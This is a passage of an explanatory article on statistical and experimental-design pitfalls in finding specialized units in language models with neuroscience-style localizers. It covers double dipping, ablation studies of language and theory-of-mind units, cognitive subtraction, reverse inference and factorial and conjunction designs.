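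Researchers can also shuffle the condition labels, repeat the analysis and count how often a result as strong occurs by chance. Applying the same shuffle to every unit preserves the correlations between units, which can make false positives occur in large groups. Ranka and Chopra did this 10,000 times for 246 combinations of layer and image noise, and their strongest effect had a p-value below 0.0001. They had also named three layers of interest before looking at the results, which is the simplest way to reduce the number of tests.

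### A significant difference can be small

Since t grows with the number of inputs, a researcher with enough of them can make almost any difference significant, so the size of the difference must be measured separately. One common measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the individual values. For the example unit, d′ is 0.3 / 0.75, or 0.4, whether there are 10 inputs per condition or 240. If both sets of values follow bell curves with the same spread, a d′ of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen treatment value exceeds a randomly chosen control value about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

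Topo-Omni shows that the statistical significance of a response can be a poor guide to its size. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues ran three contrasts from neuroscience on the model's language module and measured the response of the units each contrast selected.

| Contrast | d′ | t | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against non-words | 1.39 | 28.1 | 622 |
| Arithmetic against questions about stories | 0.54 | 34.9 | 586 |
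| False beliefs against false photographs | 0.15 | 25.4 | 598 |

All three p-values are below 0.001 and the t-values are similar, but the difference for language is more than nine times as large as for false beliefs. By the same bell-curve calculation, a treatment value exceeds a control value about 84% of the time for language and about 54% of the time for false beliefs. Arithmetic has the highest t of the three but less than half the d′ of language. The p-values alone therefore don't show that the language network is much more distinct than the other two.

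These tests also treated the units as the sample, not the stimuli. A t based on 598 units can show that the selected units consistently respond more to the false-belief stories used, but not that they would do the same with other stories, which is the conclusion that matters. The units aren't independent either, because the training rewarded neighbouring units for responding alike. Testing each unit separately across the stimuli gives a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the t of 25.4. When AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues did this and controlled the false discovery rate, no theory-of-mind unit passed at 0.001, and they had to relax the threshold to 0.05 for this contrast alone.

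They also used Topo-Omni to look for undiscovered regions in the human brain. An algorithm grouped two-second film segments, partly by how strongly each group activated the model's units, and the researchers then checked scans of 83 people who had watched the films. A group of natural landscapes and a group of animals were each associated with activity in the prefrontal cortex. But all 105 landscape segments came from one video, and all 135 animal segments came from one video. The large number of people supports a conclusion about other viewers, but it does little to show that the response was to landscapes in general, since anything else peculiar to that video, such as its soundtrack or camera work, could have produced the same result. The researchers say that independent stimuli are needed to confirm the regions.

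Some researchers select units by the size of the difference in activation rather than its statistical significance. Ranka and Chopra kept every channel whose standardized difference was at least 0.5 in either direction. (A channel is a set of units in an image network that apply the same filter at different positions in the image.) This rule excludes differences that are significant but tiny. When there are few inputs, though, the rule alone offers little protection against chance, because small samples can produce large differences even when the treatment has no effect.

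### Selecting and measuring on the same inputs

If a researcher uses the same inputs to choose the units that responded most and to measure how strongly they responded, the estimate will be too high. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

The error is easy to see in a network where no unit responds to the contrast. With ten stories per condition, the top 1% of units would all be selected by chance, but each would show a difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations on those twenty stories. On new stories, their average difference would be zero. With 240 inputs per condition, the chance differences in the top 1% would start at about 0.2 standard deviations, so more inputs reduce the problem but don't remove it. When some units do respond, the selection mixes them with units selected by chance, and even the real responders tend to be ones whose measured difference was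 larger on those particular inputs than it would be on new ones.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience in which researchers record a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by their initial activity, and the quiet ones appear to have become more active. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because they happened to fire little at the first measurement, and those would have fired more at the second even without the manipulation.

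Ranka and Chopra measured the size of this error in an artificial network. They used illusions in which two regions of a picture have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. In one layer of an image model trained to remove noise, they found 140 channels that responded differently to the two regions. Ablating these channels reduced the difference between the regions in a later layer by 43.8%. However, they had chosen the channels and measured the effect on the same 35 pictures. When they chose the channels on 34 pictures and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every picture, the median reduction was 21.8%. Ablating random sets of 140 channels reduced the difference by 4.7% on average. The chosen channels probably contribute to the difference, but only about half as much as the 43.8% figure suggested.

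The solution is to measure the units on inputs that weren't used to select them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units on half of the sentence pairs for each grammatical phenomenon and measured the effect of ablating them on the other half. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected language units with one set of sentences and non-words, then recorded the units' responses to another set. Rathi and colleagues did the same. If inputs are scarce, researchers can swap the roles of the two halves. For the visual regions of Topo-Omni, the researchers selected units on the odd-numbered runs and measured them on the even-numbered ones, or the reverse.

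Held-out inputs also show whether a selection is reliable enough to use. Tsvilodub and colleagues divided their stimuli into ten parts, then selected units using nine parts and tested them on the tenth, repeating this ten times. With most of their localizers, the selected units still distinguished treatment from control in at least eight of the ten tests. With the stricter localizers, which required units to pass several contrasts, the units did so in only five to seven. A stricter rule therefore doesn't necessarily find more reliable units, and the researchers suggest that the stricter selections may be noisier.

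Holding out inputs protects against accidents of sampling but not against confounds. A unit that responds only to the people in the false-belief stories will pass in both halves. The held-out inputs are also no longer an independent check if the researcher looks at them while still deciding how to do the analysis. Choosing the last token or the average, signed values or magnitudes, or 1% or 5% because it gives the clearest result is another form of selection. Ranka and Chopra considered four ways of combining the channels at each point in a picture, and made the maximum their main measure because it gave the clearest signal on the 35 pictures. They also reported the other three, and the effect had the same direction in all four. It would be stricter to make such choices on one set of inputs and keep another unseen until the end.

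## One treatment and one control: what was found and what it leaves open

Once researchers have identified responsive units, they can ablate them and see what the model can no longer do. Two studies did this with contrasts from neuroscience, using one treatment and one control for each function. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language models depend heavily on a small number of units that respond more to sentences than to non-words. Jamaa and colleagues applied the same method to theory of mind and arithmetic, and found no reliable evidence that ablating the selected units hurt performance on those tasks more than ablating other units did.

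### Ablating the units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi and colleagues localized language-selective units in 18 models and measured the effect of ablating them in ten of the models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two of their three sets of test questions, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, test grammar, while the third, GLUE, also covers broader skills, such as telling whether a review is positive. They counted the candidate with the highest probability as the model's answer. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results of three draws.

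Before any ablation, the ten models averaged 73.3% across the three tests. The table shows how far that average fell, calculated from each model's reported scores.

| Share of units ablated | Number in a model with 131,072 units | Points lost: language-selective units | Points lost: random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 163 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 327 | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 25.5 | 0.8 |
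| 1% | 1,310 | 28.5 | 2.4 |

For the smallest ablation, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.8 for the language-selective units and 0.1 for the random ones. Cohen's d measures the size of a difference in the same way as d′, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The p-values in the paper seem to be missing part of their scientific notation, so the effect sizes are safer to rely on.

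The largest ablation left little grammatical ability. The average score on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%, fell from 83% to 59%. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the ablated Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still finished the phrase correctly when the same number of randomly chosen units were removed instead.

Models differed in how much they relied on their few most selective units. Ablating 46 of Gemma-2B's 36,864 units lowered its score by 24 points. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points with 163 units ablated, and 21 points with 1,310. Within GLUE, ablation lowered scores much more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging its sentiment than for working out what a pronoun refers to. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks may rely on other units. But half of the models scored below 51% on GLUE before any ablation,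 and most GLUE tasks have only two possible answers, so on some tasks the models may already have been close to chance, leaving little room for their scores to fall.

The selected units also responded more to sentences than to equations, computer code or random characters. AlKhamissi and colleagues then compared the units' responses to scrambled and Jabberwocky sentences. They also used the units' activations to predict recordings of the human language network. Very small sets of language-selective units predicted the recordings better than random sets of the same size, but once the sets reached 0.5% of units, the difference was no longer significant in either of the two collections of recordings.

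The ablations are good evidence that the models need these units, but weaker evidence that the units serve language in particular. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, because it no longer understands the question. Ablating units that the whole model relies on would produce the same result, if those units happened to respond more to sentences. Gemma-2B may have units that the whole model relies on, since it lost 9 points when the researchers ablated a random 1% of its units, while every other model lost less than 3. Perhaps one of the three random draws included a unit that nearly everything depended on. Showing that the units serve language would require tasks that a model can still do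 without them, and ideally a double dissociation.

### Weaker results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the arithmetic and theory-of-mind contrasts, ablating 1% of the units in ten models trained to follow instructions. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, a set of 4,914 four-option mathematics questions, and the theory-of-mind units on ToMi, a set of short stories in which somebody moves an object. The model must say where a character thinks the object is.

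Averaged over the ten models, accuracy on MATH fell from 37.5% to 34.3% when the researchers ablated the selected units, and to 35.7% when they ablated random ones. Accuracy on ToMi fell from 64.9% to 60.0% with the selected units ablated and to 60.1% with random ones ablated, so the theory-of-mind units were on average no more important than random ones. On the false-belief questions alone, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy slightly more, by 10.8 points compared with 7.9 for random ones.

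The researchers report signs of specialization for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four. Some models showed the opposite pattern. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, lost 4 points on ToMi without its theory-of-mind units but 17 points without random units. Among ten models, a few could show the expected pattern by chance.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also predicted that ablating the arithmetic units would lower scores more on harder questions, since the multiple-demand network in people responds to difficulty. They reported this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5-Mini. But their detailed scores for Phi show a loss of 14 points on the easiest questions and 5 on the hardest. This may be partly because Phi started only 7 points above guessing on the hardest questions, so its score couldn't fall much further.

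Several other models had the same problem. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on MATH before any ablation, when guessing would give 25%. On ToMi, three of the ten models averaged within two points of 50%, the score from guessing between the two options. One of them, LLaMA-3.2-3B, answered 93% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 10% of the false-belief ones, as a model would if it nearly always named the object's current location. Ablation can't reveal which units support an ability the model lacks.

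### A larger test with stricter comparisons

Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models ranged from 3 to 90 billion parameters. The team used the same two contrasts, with 10 stories per condition for theory of mind and 100 problems per condition for arithmetic. In each model they compared the effects of ablating three sets of units: the 1% with the highest t-values ("top"), the 1% with the lowest ("bottom") and a random 1%, which they drew 15 times.

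For theory of mind, they also added OpenToM, which has longer and more realistic stories, and FanToM, which consists of conversations that characters join and leave, so some characters miss information. For mathematics, they added two tests with images for the vision-language models.

If the contrasts had found the right units, ablating the top units should have done the most damage, but it did not reliably do so in either domain. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the top arithmetic units did more damage than ablating the top theory-of-mind units.

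Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the contrasts may not identify the units a task depends on. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the theory-of-mind contrast finds a theory-of-mind network. The team didn't test the language contrast, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

### Why the language contrast worked better

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

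| | Language (AlKhamissi) | Reasoning and theory of mind (AlKhamissi) | Reasoning and theory of mind (Jamaa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per condition | 240 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 |
| Scoring | most probable answer | most probable answer | letter the model writes |
| Comparison units | random | random | random and bottom |
| Did the selected units matter more? | clearly, on average | in a few models | not reliably |

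The small number of inputs probably explains much of the failure with theory of mind, because a ranking based on only ten stories per condition selects many units by chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran their theory-of-mind contrasts on 20 models, using 1,400 items generated by a language model. Ablating the selected units reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than ablating units that responded equally to both conditions, but the difference was small. Ablating the second group caused about three quarters as much loss, and only three of the eight ways of selecting units clearly contributed to the difference. A shortage of inputs is also a less convincing explanation for the arithmetic contrast, which had 100 problems per condition.

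The scoring rules count different things as mistakes. Suppose an ablated model gives a probability of 0.02 to the right answer, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.97 to nonsense. AlKhamissi and colleagues would mark it correct, because they compared only the candidate answers. It would probably fail under the rule used by Jamaa and colleagues, who had the model write the letter of its choice. Their scores therefore also drop when ablation damages the model's ability to follow the question's format, which could hide a smaller effect on theory of mind. But scoring can't be the main explanation, because AlKhamissi and colleagues used the more lenient scoring with the same contrasts and still found little difference on average.

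Jamaa and colleagues were surprised that ablating the bottom units hurt performance. But these units respond more strongly to the control condition, which for arithmetic was a set of easy sums, and units that respond to easy sums could plausibly help with MATH. The damage is therefore only weak evidence against the method. The comparison with random units is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the bottom units do.

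Language is also a much broader function than theory of mind. Every question in every test consists of text, so damage to language affects all of them. Reasoning about a belief is only one step in answering a ToMi question, since the model must also read the story, keep track of the object and pick one of the options. When Tsvilodub and colleagues ablated theory-of-mind units, the models also got worse at a task that only required keeping track of objects. Similarly, the arithmetic units could have mattered for theory of mind because the arithmetic contrast picked out units that many tasks share. Testing the model on an unrelated task, such as grammar, with those units ablated would help show whether the damage was general.

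The way researchers rank the units can also change the conclusion. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, searched 17 models for units selective for one language over another. They ablated the units and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text in each language. The damage was uneven, but the imbalance reversed when they ranked the units by a different measure.

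Language models probably do have specialized units for reasoning. Han and colleagues later found largely separate neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning in six models. They used minimal pairs and estimated each neuron's effect on the answer instead of ranking units by their response alone.

### What one contrast can't distinguish

Even the successful language contrast leaves open what the units respond to. Let $w$ be 1 if an input has real words and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g$ be 1 if it has grammatical structure and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence has $w = g = 1$, and a list of non-words has $w = g = 0$. Now consider four units with these activations:

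- Unit A: $w$
- Unit B: $g$
- Unit C: $(w + g)/2$
- Unit D: $\max(0,\; w + g - 1)$

Units A, B, C and D all have an activation of 1 on sentences and 0 on non-words, so the contrast is 1 for each. Unit A responds to words, B to grammar, and C to either, but more strongly to both together. Unit D responds only when words and grammar occur together. Collecting more sentences wouldn't help tell the four units apart.

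A natural solution is to add one component at a time. If scrambled words contain everything in a sentence except its grammar, subtracting the response to scrambled words from the response to sentences should leave the response to grammar. Neuroscientists call this method cognitive subtraction. It assumes that adding a component to a task leaves the other components unchanged, so the added component has the same effect in any context. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* traces this assumption, called pure insertion, to cognitive psychology.

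Unit D violates this assumption. Adding grammar to real words raises its activation from 0 to 1, but adding grammar to non-words leaves it at 0. Anyone who ran only the first subtraction would call D a grammar unit, and anyone who ran only the second would conclude that it was unrelated to grammar.

Karl Friston and his colleagues made this objection in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They argued that pure insertion doesn't hold for the way neurons carry out mental processes, and gave an example from an experiment on naming objects. An area in the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognize an object. Retrieving an object's name doesn't activate this area by itself, but it strongly changes the area's response to objects. Subtracting recognition from recognition plus naming would therefore show a difference there. A researcher who assumed pure insertion would attribute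 the difference to naming alone, even though it occurs only when the person is also recognizing an object. Friston and his colleagues recommended designs that test for such interactions directly.

Other neuroscientists have also questioned subtraction. Research reported by Case Western Reserve University challenged the related assumption that any extra activity must come from extra processes that the task sets off. The cognitive scientist Anthony Jack said few researchers had thought to question it. In a network, too, a positive contrast may arise because the control inputs lower a unit's activation, even if the unit doesn't respond specially to the treatment.

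The assumption of pure insertion is no safer in artificial networks than in brains. After adding up its inputs, a layer applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero, which lets a unit behave like D. Without such functions, a stack of ordinary layers could compute no more than a single layer. Many transformers also rescale each token's vector before every step, so adding a large component reduces the relative size of everything already there.

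Subtraction is still a useful first step. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to measuring brain activity with light, recommends starting with it and using several different controls to check how specific a response is. AlKhamissi and colleagues' equations and computer code were controls of this kind. They made it less likely that the units respond to any orderly string of symbols, but they couldn't distinguish between A, B, C and D.

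### Reasoning backwards from an active unit

Suppose a researcher finds units that respond more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories, and the same units then become active while the model is replying to a customer's complaint. This would not be enough to show that the model is reasoning about what the customer believes.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this reverse inference. A localizer experiment starts with a process and finds where activity rises, whereas reverse inference starts with the activity and concludes that the process is taking place. This would be logically valid only if the region were active during that process and at no other time. Otherwise the activity is evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength:

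$$\frac{P(X \mid Z)}{P(\text{not } X \mid Z)} = \frac{P(Z \mid X)}{P(Z \mid \text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}$$

Here $X$ means that the process is taking place and $Z$ means that the region is active. The last fraction is the odds of $X$ before seeing the activity. It is multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is large only if the region is active much more often during the process than at other times.

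Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of published brain-imaging experiments, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is 2.3. Seeing activity there should therefore raise a 50% estimate that a task involved language to 69%, which Poldrack considered weak evidence. Smaller regions were more informative, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres across and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres across.

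The starting odds can matter even more. For example, a unit might be active on 90% of texts that involve a false belief and 30% of all other texts, which gives a Bayes factor of 3. If one text in 50 involves a false belief, a text that activates the unit has only about a 6% chance of involving one. The localizer can't measure how often a unit is active on all other texts, because its control condition contains only stories about outdated photographs, maps and records.

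This figure is easier to obtain for a network than for a brain. Poldrack had to rely on experiments others had published, while a researcher can run thousands of varied texts through a network and count how often the unit is active. Someone still has to decide which of those texts involve reasoning about beliefs. Poldrack had the same difficulty, because the database sorted experiments into categories as broad as "memory" and "reasoning".

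### The case for studying one condition

The objections so far favour more varied experiments, but there is also an argument for keeping to a single situation. A description of what a network does in one situation might be both accurate and simple enough to follow, whereas a description of everything it does may be as hard to understand as the network itself.

Work on single neurons supports this argument. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, simulated neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch from a rat's whiskers. Such a neuron receives thousands of inputs per second, and its response depends on where and when they reach its branches and how the branches behave electrically. The researchers analyzed only responses to something moving a single whisker while the animal isn't actively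 exploring with it.

*An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* reports that a short rule was enough to predict the neurons' responses in that condition. The rule adds up the active inputs, weighted by location and timing, and subtracts a penalty if the neuron has just fired. The researchers arrived at the same rule for different simulated neurons. They also predicted that most of the variation in real responses comes from the neurons' inputs, and only a little from their shapes and physical properties.

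The same strategy could suit safety research. A researcher worried about deception could concentrate on situations in which the model would gain by deceiving, without having to explain how it writes poetry.

The disadvantage is that the rule may fail elsewhere. *Prediction of primary somatosensory neuron activity during active tactile exploration* (Campagner, Evans and colleagues, 2016) studied the sensory neurons that carry signals from the whiskers towards the brain. Neuroscientists understood these neurons well from experiments in which the experimenter moved the whisker. Campagner and colleagues recorded them in awake mice exploring a pole, and found that the rotational forces on the whisker predicted the neurons' activity well but its angle predicted it poorly. When an experimenter moves a whisker, its angle and the forces on it tend to change together, so a rule based on angle can look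 correct until the animal moves the whisker itself. The people's names in the false-belief stories could mislead a researcher in the same way.

Bast and colleagues studied only one condition, but they fitted their rule to many patterns of input within it, which is how they could tell that location and timing both mattered. So their success doesn't justify relying on a single contrast either. A comparable study of theory of mind might use only stories in which somebody moves an object, but vary who sees the move, how many places the object has been, and whether the question is about a belief or the object itself.

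## Several treatments in one design: factorial, graded and conjunction experiments

A sentence differs from a list of non-words in having both real words and grammar. To separate their effects, a researcher can add scrambled words, which are real but have no grammar, and Jabberwocky, which has grammar but nonsense in place of most of its words. An experiment that tests every combination of two or more properties is called a factorial design. This one is a 2 × 2 design because two properties with two values each give four conditions.

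### Four conditions instead of two

Suppose three units have these average activations:

| | Sentences (S) | Scrambled words (W) | Jabberwocky (J) | Scrambled non-words (N) | S − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Unit 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The contrast between sentences and non-words is 5 for all three. The full design gives three more numbers for each unit. The main effect of a property is the difference it makes on average, over both values of the other property:

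$$\text{words} = \frac{S+W}{2}-\frac{J+N}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{grammar} = \frac{S+J}{2}-\frac{W+N}{2}$$

The interaction is the effect of grammar on real words minus the effect of grammar on non-words:

$$(S-W)-(J-N) = S-W-J+N$$

For unit 1, the main effect of words is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, the main effect of grammar is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the interaction is 6 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 3.

| | Main effect of words | Main effect of grammar | Interaction |
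|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 2 responds to real words in any order, and unit 3 responds to grammar with or without real words. Unit 1 responds a little to real words and more when they form a sentence. Its main effect of grammar, 1.5, is misleading by itself because it is the average of an effect of 3 on real words and no effect on non-words. When an interaction is large, it is better to report the effects separately for each context.

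In every row the two main effects add up to 5, which is S − N. For any unit, the main effects add up to S − N because the interaction cancels out. So a researcher who measures activation only on sentences and non-words learns nothing about the interaction.

Scrambled words alone would be enough to tell these three units apart, but not to tell unit 1 from a unit with activations of 6 on sentences, 3 on scrambled words, 4 on Jabberwocky and 1 on scrambled non-words. These two units differ only on Jabberwocky, so in general all four conditions are necessary. The new unit's interaction is zero, because real words always add 2 and grammar always adds 3. Measuring the interaction also tests pure insertion, an assumption that cognitive subtraction requires.

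Dividing 480 inputs among four conditions leaves 120 in each, but every input counts towards both main effects. If activations vary equally in all conditions, each main effect is as precise as a single contrast with 240 inputs per condition. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction as big as a main effect takes about four times as many inputs.

Neuroscientists have argued about this trade-off. Rebecca Saxe and her colleagues, who defended separate localizers, objected that a full factorial design uses scanning time on conditions of no interest to the researchers. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that the extra data still help to estimate how much responses vary. They also argued that a separate localizer assumes a region's selectivity is the same in every context. For example, the region found while people do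 a memory task with faces and objects may differ from the region that responds to faces during the main experiment. They recommended making the localizer's contrast one of the crossed properties in the main experiment.

Their proposal also avoids some circular analysis. In a balanced design, choosing units by the main effect of words doesn't bias the estimate of the other main effect or of the interaction. Choosing them by S − N, as the usual language localizer does, inflates both main effects and leaves only the interaction unbiased. Researchers who use that localizer therefore need new inputs to measure the main effects.

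An interaction can also depend on where in the computation the researcher records. For example, a neuron might start at −2, add 2 for real words and 2 for grammar, and then replace negative values with zero. Before the last step, its values for S, W, J and N are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the interaction is zero. After that step, the −2 becomes 0 and the interaction is 2. Henson (2011), in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, argues that if both the processes and the measurement can be nonlinear, even a property that raises the response in one context and lowers it in another doesn't show whether more than one module is involved.

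### How language units respond to the four conditions

AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the responses of their language-selective units to new inputs from all four conditions. The average pattern across ten models resembled that of the human language network, which responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern, so this order isn't common to all units in these models.

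Since the researchers had chosen the units for responding more to sentences than to non-words, the two middle results are the informative ones. They suggest that the selected units, as a group, respond to both words and grammar, but they don't show that any single unit does. If half the units behaved like unit 2 and half like unit 3, the averages would be 6, 3.5, 3.5 and 1, which is the same order. Calculating the main effects and interaction for each unit would show whether any of them responds to both.

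The match with the brain was weaker in the topographic model TopoLM. Rathi and colleagues measured the average magnitude of activation in each of its language clusters. Sentences produced more activation than Jabberwocky and non-words, but the full profile did not match the brain's. A version without the spatial layout didn't match the brain's profile either, so they suspect the mismatch comes from the underlying transformer rather than the layout.

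*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars built from nested phrases, as in human languages, with invented grammars based on word positions. Models are trained on a great deal of text of the first kind, so different neurons might respond to the two grammars only because one is familiar. To address this confound, the researchers repeated the comparison with Jabberwocky sentences, which use invented words. They had predicted that the neurons important for English would matter little for Jabberwocky, but the neurons important for each overlapped significantly, so the shared neurons can't depend entirely on familiar vocabulary.

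The sentence localizer originally had four conditions. *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues, 2024) recounts that neuroscientists included them to find regions specialized for words or for grammar. Several studies found no such regions in the brain, so researchers simplified the localizer to sentences and non-words. That reason may not hold for a language model, where units like 2 and 3 could well exist. The two-condition version would select both and treat them as one network.

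### Graded designs

A graded design gives a property of the input several values instead of two. Plotting a unit's activation against those values produces a tuning curve, which can reveal responses that a two-condition contrast misses. For example, a unit that responds most to lines at 45 degrees may respond equally to horizontal and vertical lines, in which case the contrast between those two would be zero.

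Shain and colleagues combined a graded property with a two-valued one, repeating an influential 2011 study by Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene. Each item had 12 words, which were either unconnected, grouped into connected chunks of two, three, four or six words, or joined in a single sentence. Some items also had Jabberwocky versions.

The design separates three things a brain region might respond to. If it responds to the meanings of individual words, its curve for real words should lie above its curve for Jabberwocky. If it responds to grammar, both curves should rise as the chunks get longer. If it responds to the combined meaning of several words, the curve for real words should rise more steeply. Each of these responses can be present or absent, which gives eight possible profiles.

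Pallier and colleagues reported regions with nearly identical curves for real words and Jabberwocky, as expected of a region that processes only grammar. But they showed the two kinds of text to different groups of people. Shain and colleagues showed both to the same 40 people and found no such region. Every language region responded differently to real words and Jabberwocky. The response to Jabberwocky rose with chunk length in all but one region. The rise was steeper for real words across the network as a whole, but about the same for both in the posterior temporal region.

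In a further experiment, most of the chunks (86.5%) were stretches of ordinary text that did not form complete grammatical phrases. The response rose with length about as much as before, so the regions seem to respond to the amount of coherent text, not specifically to the completion of phrases.

Graded designs assume that nothing else relevant changes along the scale. Longer chunks also differ from shorter ones on several other measures of how hard a text is to process, and testing more lengths doesn't remove that confound. The researcher must also choose how to space the values. The response grew less between 6 and 12 words than at shorter lengths, so a straight line fits poorly if the horizontal axis counts words. It might fit well if each step along the axis doubles the length. A comparison of two slopes can therefore depend on the spacing. If the tested values are far apart, the experiment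 can also miss a narrow peak between them.

### Conjunction designs

In a conjunction design, researchers run several contrasts that share one property but otherwise differ as much as possible, then keep only what responds in all of them. Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, illustrated this with the retrieval of a word's sound. Four areas, including parts of the left temporal lobe and the cerebellum, were active whether people named words, objects, letters or colours. These areas can't be responding specifically to reading or to recognizing objects, because each activity is missing from some of the tasks.

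The conjunction method assumes that the contrasts share only the property of interest. If every treatment mentions people and no control does, a unit that responds to people will pass all the contrasts. The method also assumes that the process works the same way each time. A unit that responds to beliefs in stories but not in conversations would fail, even though it is of interest. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, therefore recommend a factorial design, which uses a conjunction to find what the tasks have in common and interactions to find what is specific to each.

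The statistics of conjunctions are easy to get wrong. Suppose a unit's t-values in three independent contrasts are all at least 1.3. A unit that responds in none of the contrasts has about a 10% chance of reaching 1.3 in each, and about a 0.1% chance of reaching it in all three. The result is therefore good evidence that the unit responds in at least one contrast, but not that it responds in all three. A unit that responds very strongly in two contrasts but not in the third would still have about a 10% chance of reaching 1.3 in all three.

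*Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) found that neuroscientists very often made this mistake, using a test built into widely used software. A valid conjunction requires every contrast to be significant by itself, so the researcher compares the smallest t-value with the usual threshold. This comparison is valid even if the contrasts share a control condition. The stricter rule misses more real responses. If three independent contrasts each have an 80% chance of detecting a unit's response, the chance that all three detect it is about 51%.

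### A conjunction test for theory of mind

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied this method to language models to test whether they use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's accuracy on theory of mind also predicted its accuracy on pragmatics better than its general language ability did. Shared units could explain both results, but so could a broader ability that the language tests didn't measure.

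The team adapted four sets of stimuli from neuroscience:

| Set | What the treatment items involve |
|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | false beliefs and desires |
| CommunicativeIntent | what a speaker means, including irony and deceit |
| GameBeliefs | what players believe in games about dividing money |
| MoralIntent | intentions and responsibility |

In GameBeliefs, a treatment item and its control use the same story. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch records the offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The treatment question asks what Ben believes about the offer, while the control question asks how much money Ben will have. Using the same story removes the differences in characters and vocabulary that weakened older comparisons between stories about beliefs and stories about photographs.

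LatentBeliefs has several treatments and several controls. One control describes people without asking about their thoughts, and another uses outdated photographs and records. A simple localizer pools all the treatments and compares them with all the controls. The conjunctive version compares every treatment $T_j$ with every control $C_k$ and gives unit $i$ its lowest t-value:

$$m_i = \min_{j,k}\; t_i(T_j, C_k)$$

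A unit might have an activation of 5 on any text about people and 0 on everything else. Its average is 5 on the treatments but only 2.5 on an equal mix of the two controls, so the simple localizer may select it. The conjunctive localizer should reject it, because its activation is no higher on false beliefs than on descriptions of people.

The researchers ranked the significant units by the absolute size of $m_i$ to choose the top 1%, which is questionable. If the significance test was two-sided, a unit could also qualify by responding much less to one treatment than to one control, which is the opposite of what a conjunction experiment should find.

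The four sets, their combinations and the two methods gave the researchers eight localizers. Ablating the selected units, as the previous section described, hurt performance on theory of mind and pragmatics only slightly more than ablating units that responded about equally to treatment and control. For pragmatics, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 0.30. If that figure is in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of analysis, a model's accuracy would fall from 60% to about 53%, compared with about 54% after ablating the comparison units.

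There was no clear loss on tests of grammar and simple inference, but the estimate ranged from a small improvement to a loss of 0.35, which would be larger than the loss on pragmatics. The results also didn't clearly support the researchers' prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than these language tests. So there is some evidence that the two abilities share units, but little that those units are specific to social reasoning.

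The conjunctive method made less difference than one would expect from the argument for it. It shared about half its units with the simple method for LatentBeliefs and about two thirds for CommunicativeIntent, and ablating its units did not cause clearly different damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the methods may be interchangeable, and that only some of the selected units may cause the effect. Another possibility is that the conjunction removed some units that respond to the wrong thing but also, because of noise, some that respond to the right one.

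### Subtracting several explanations in turn

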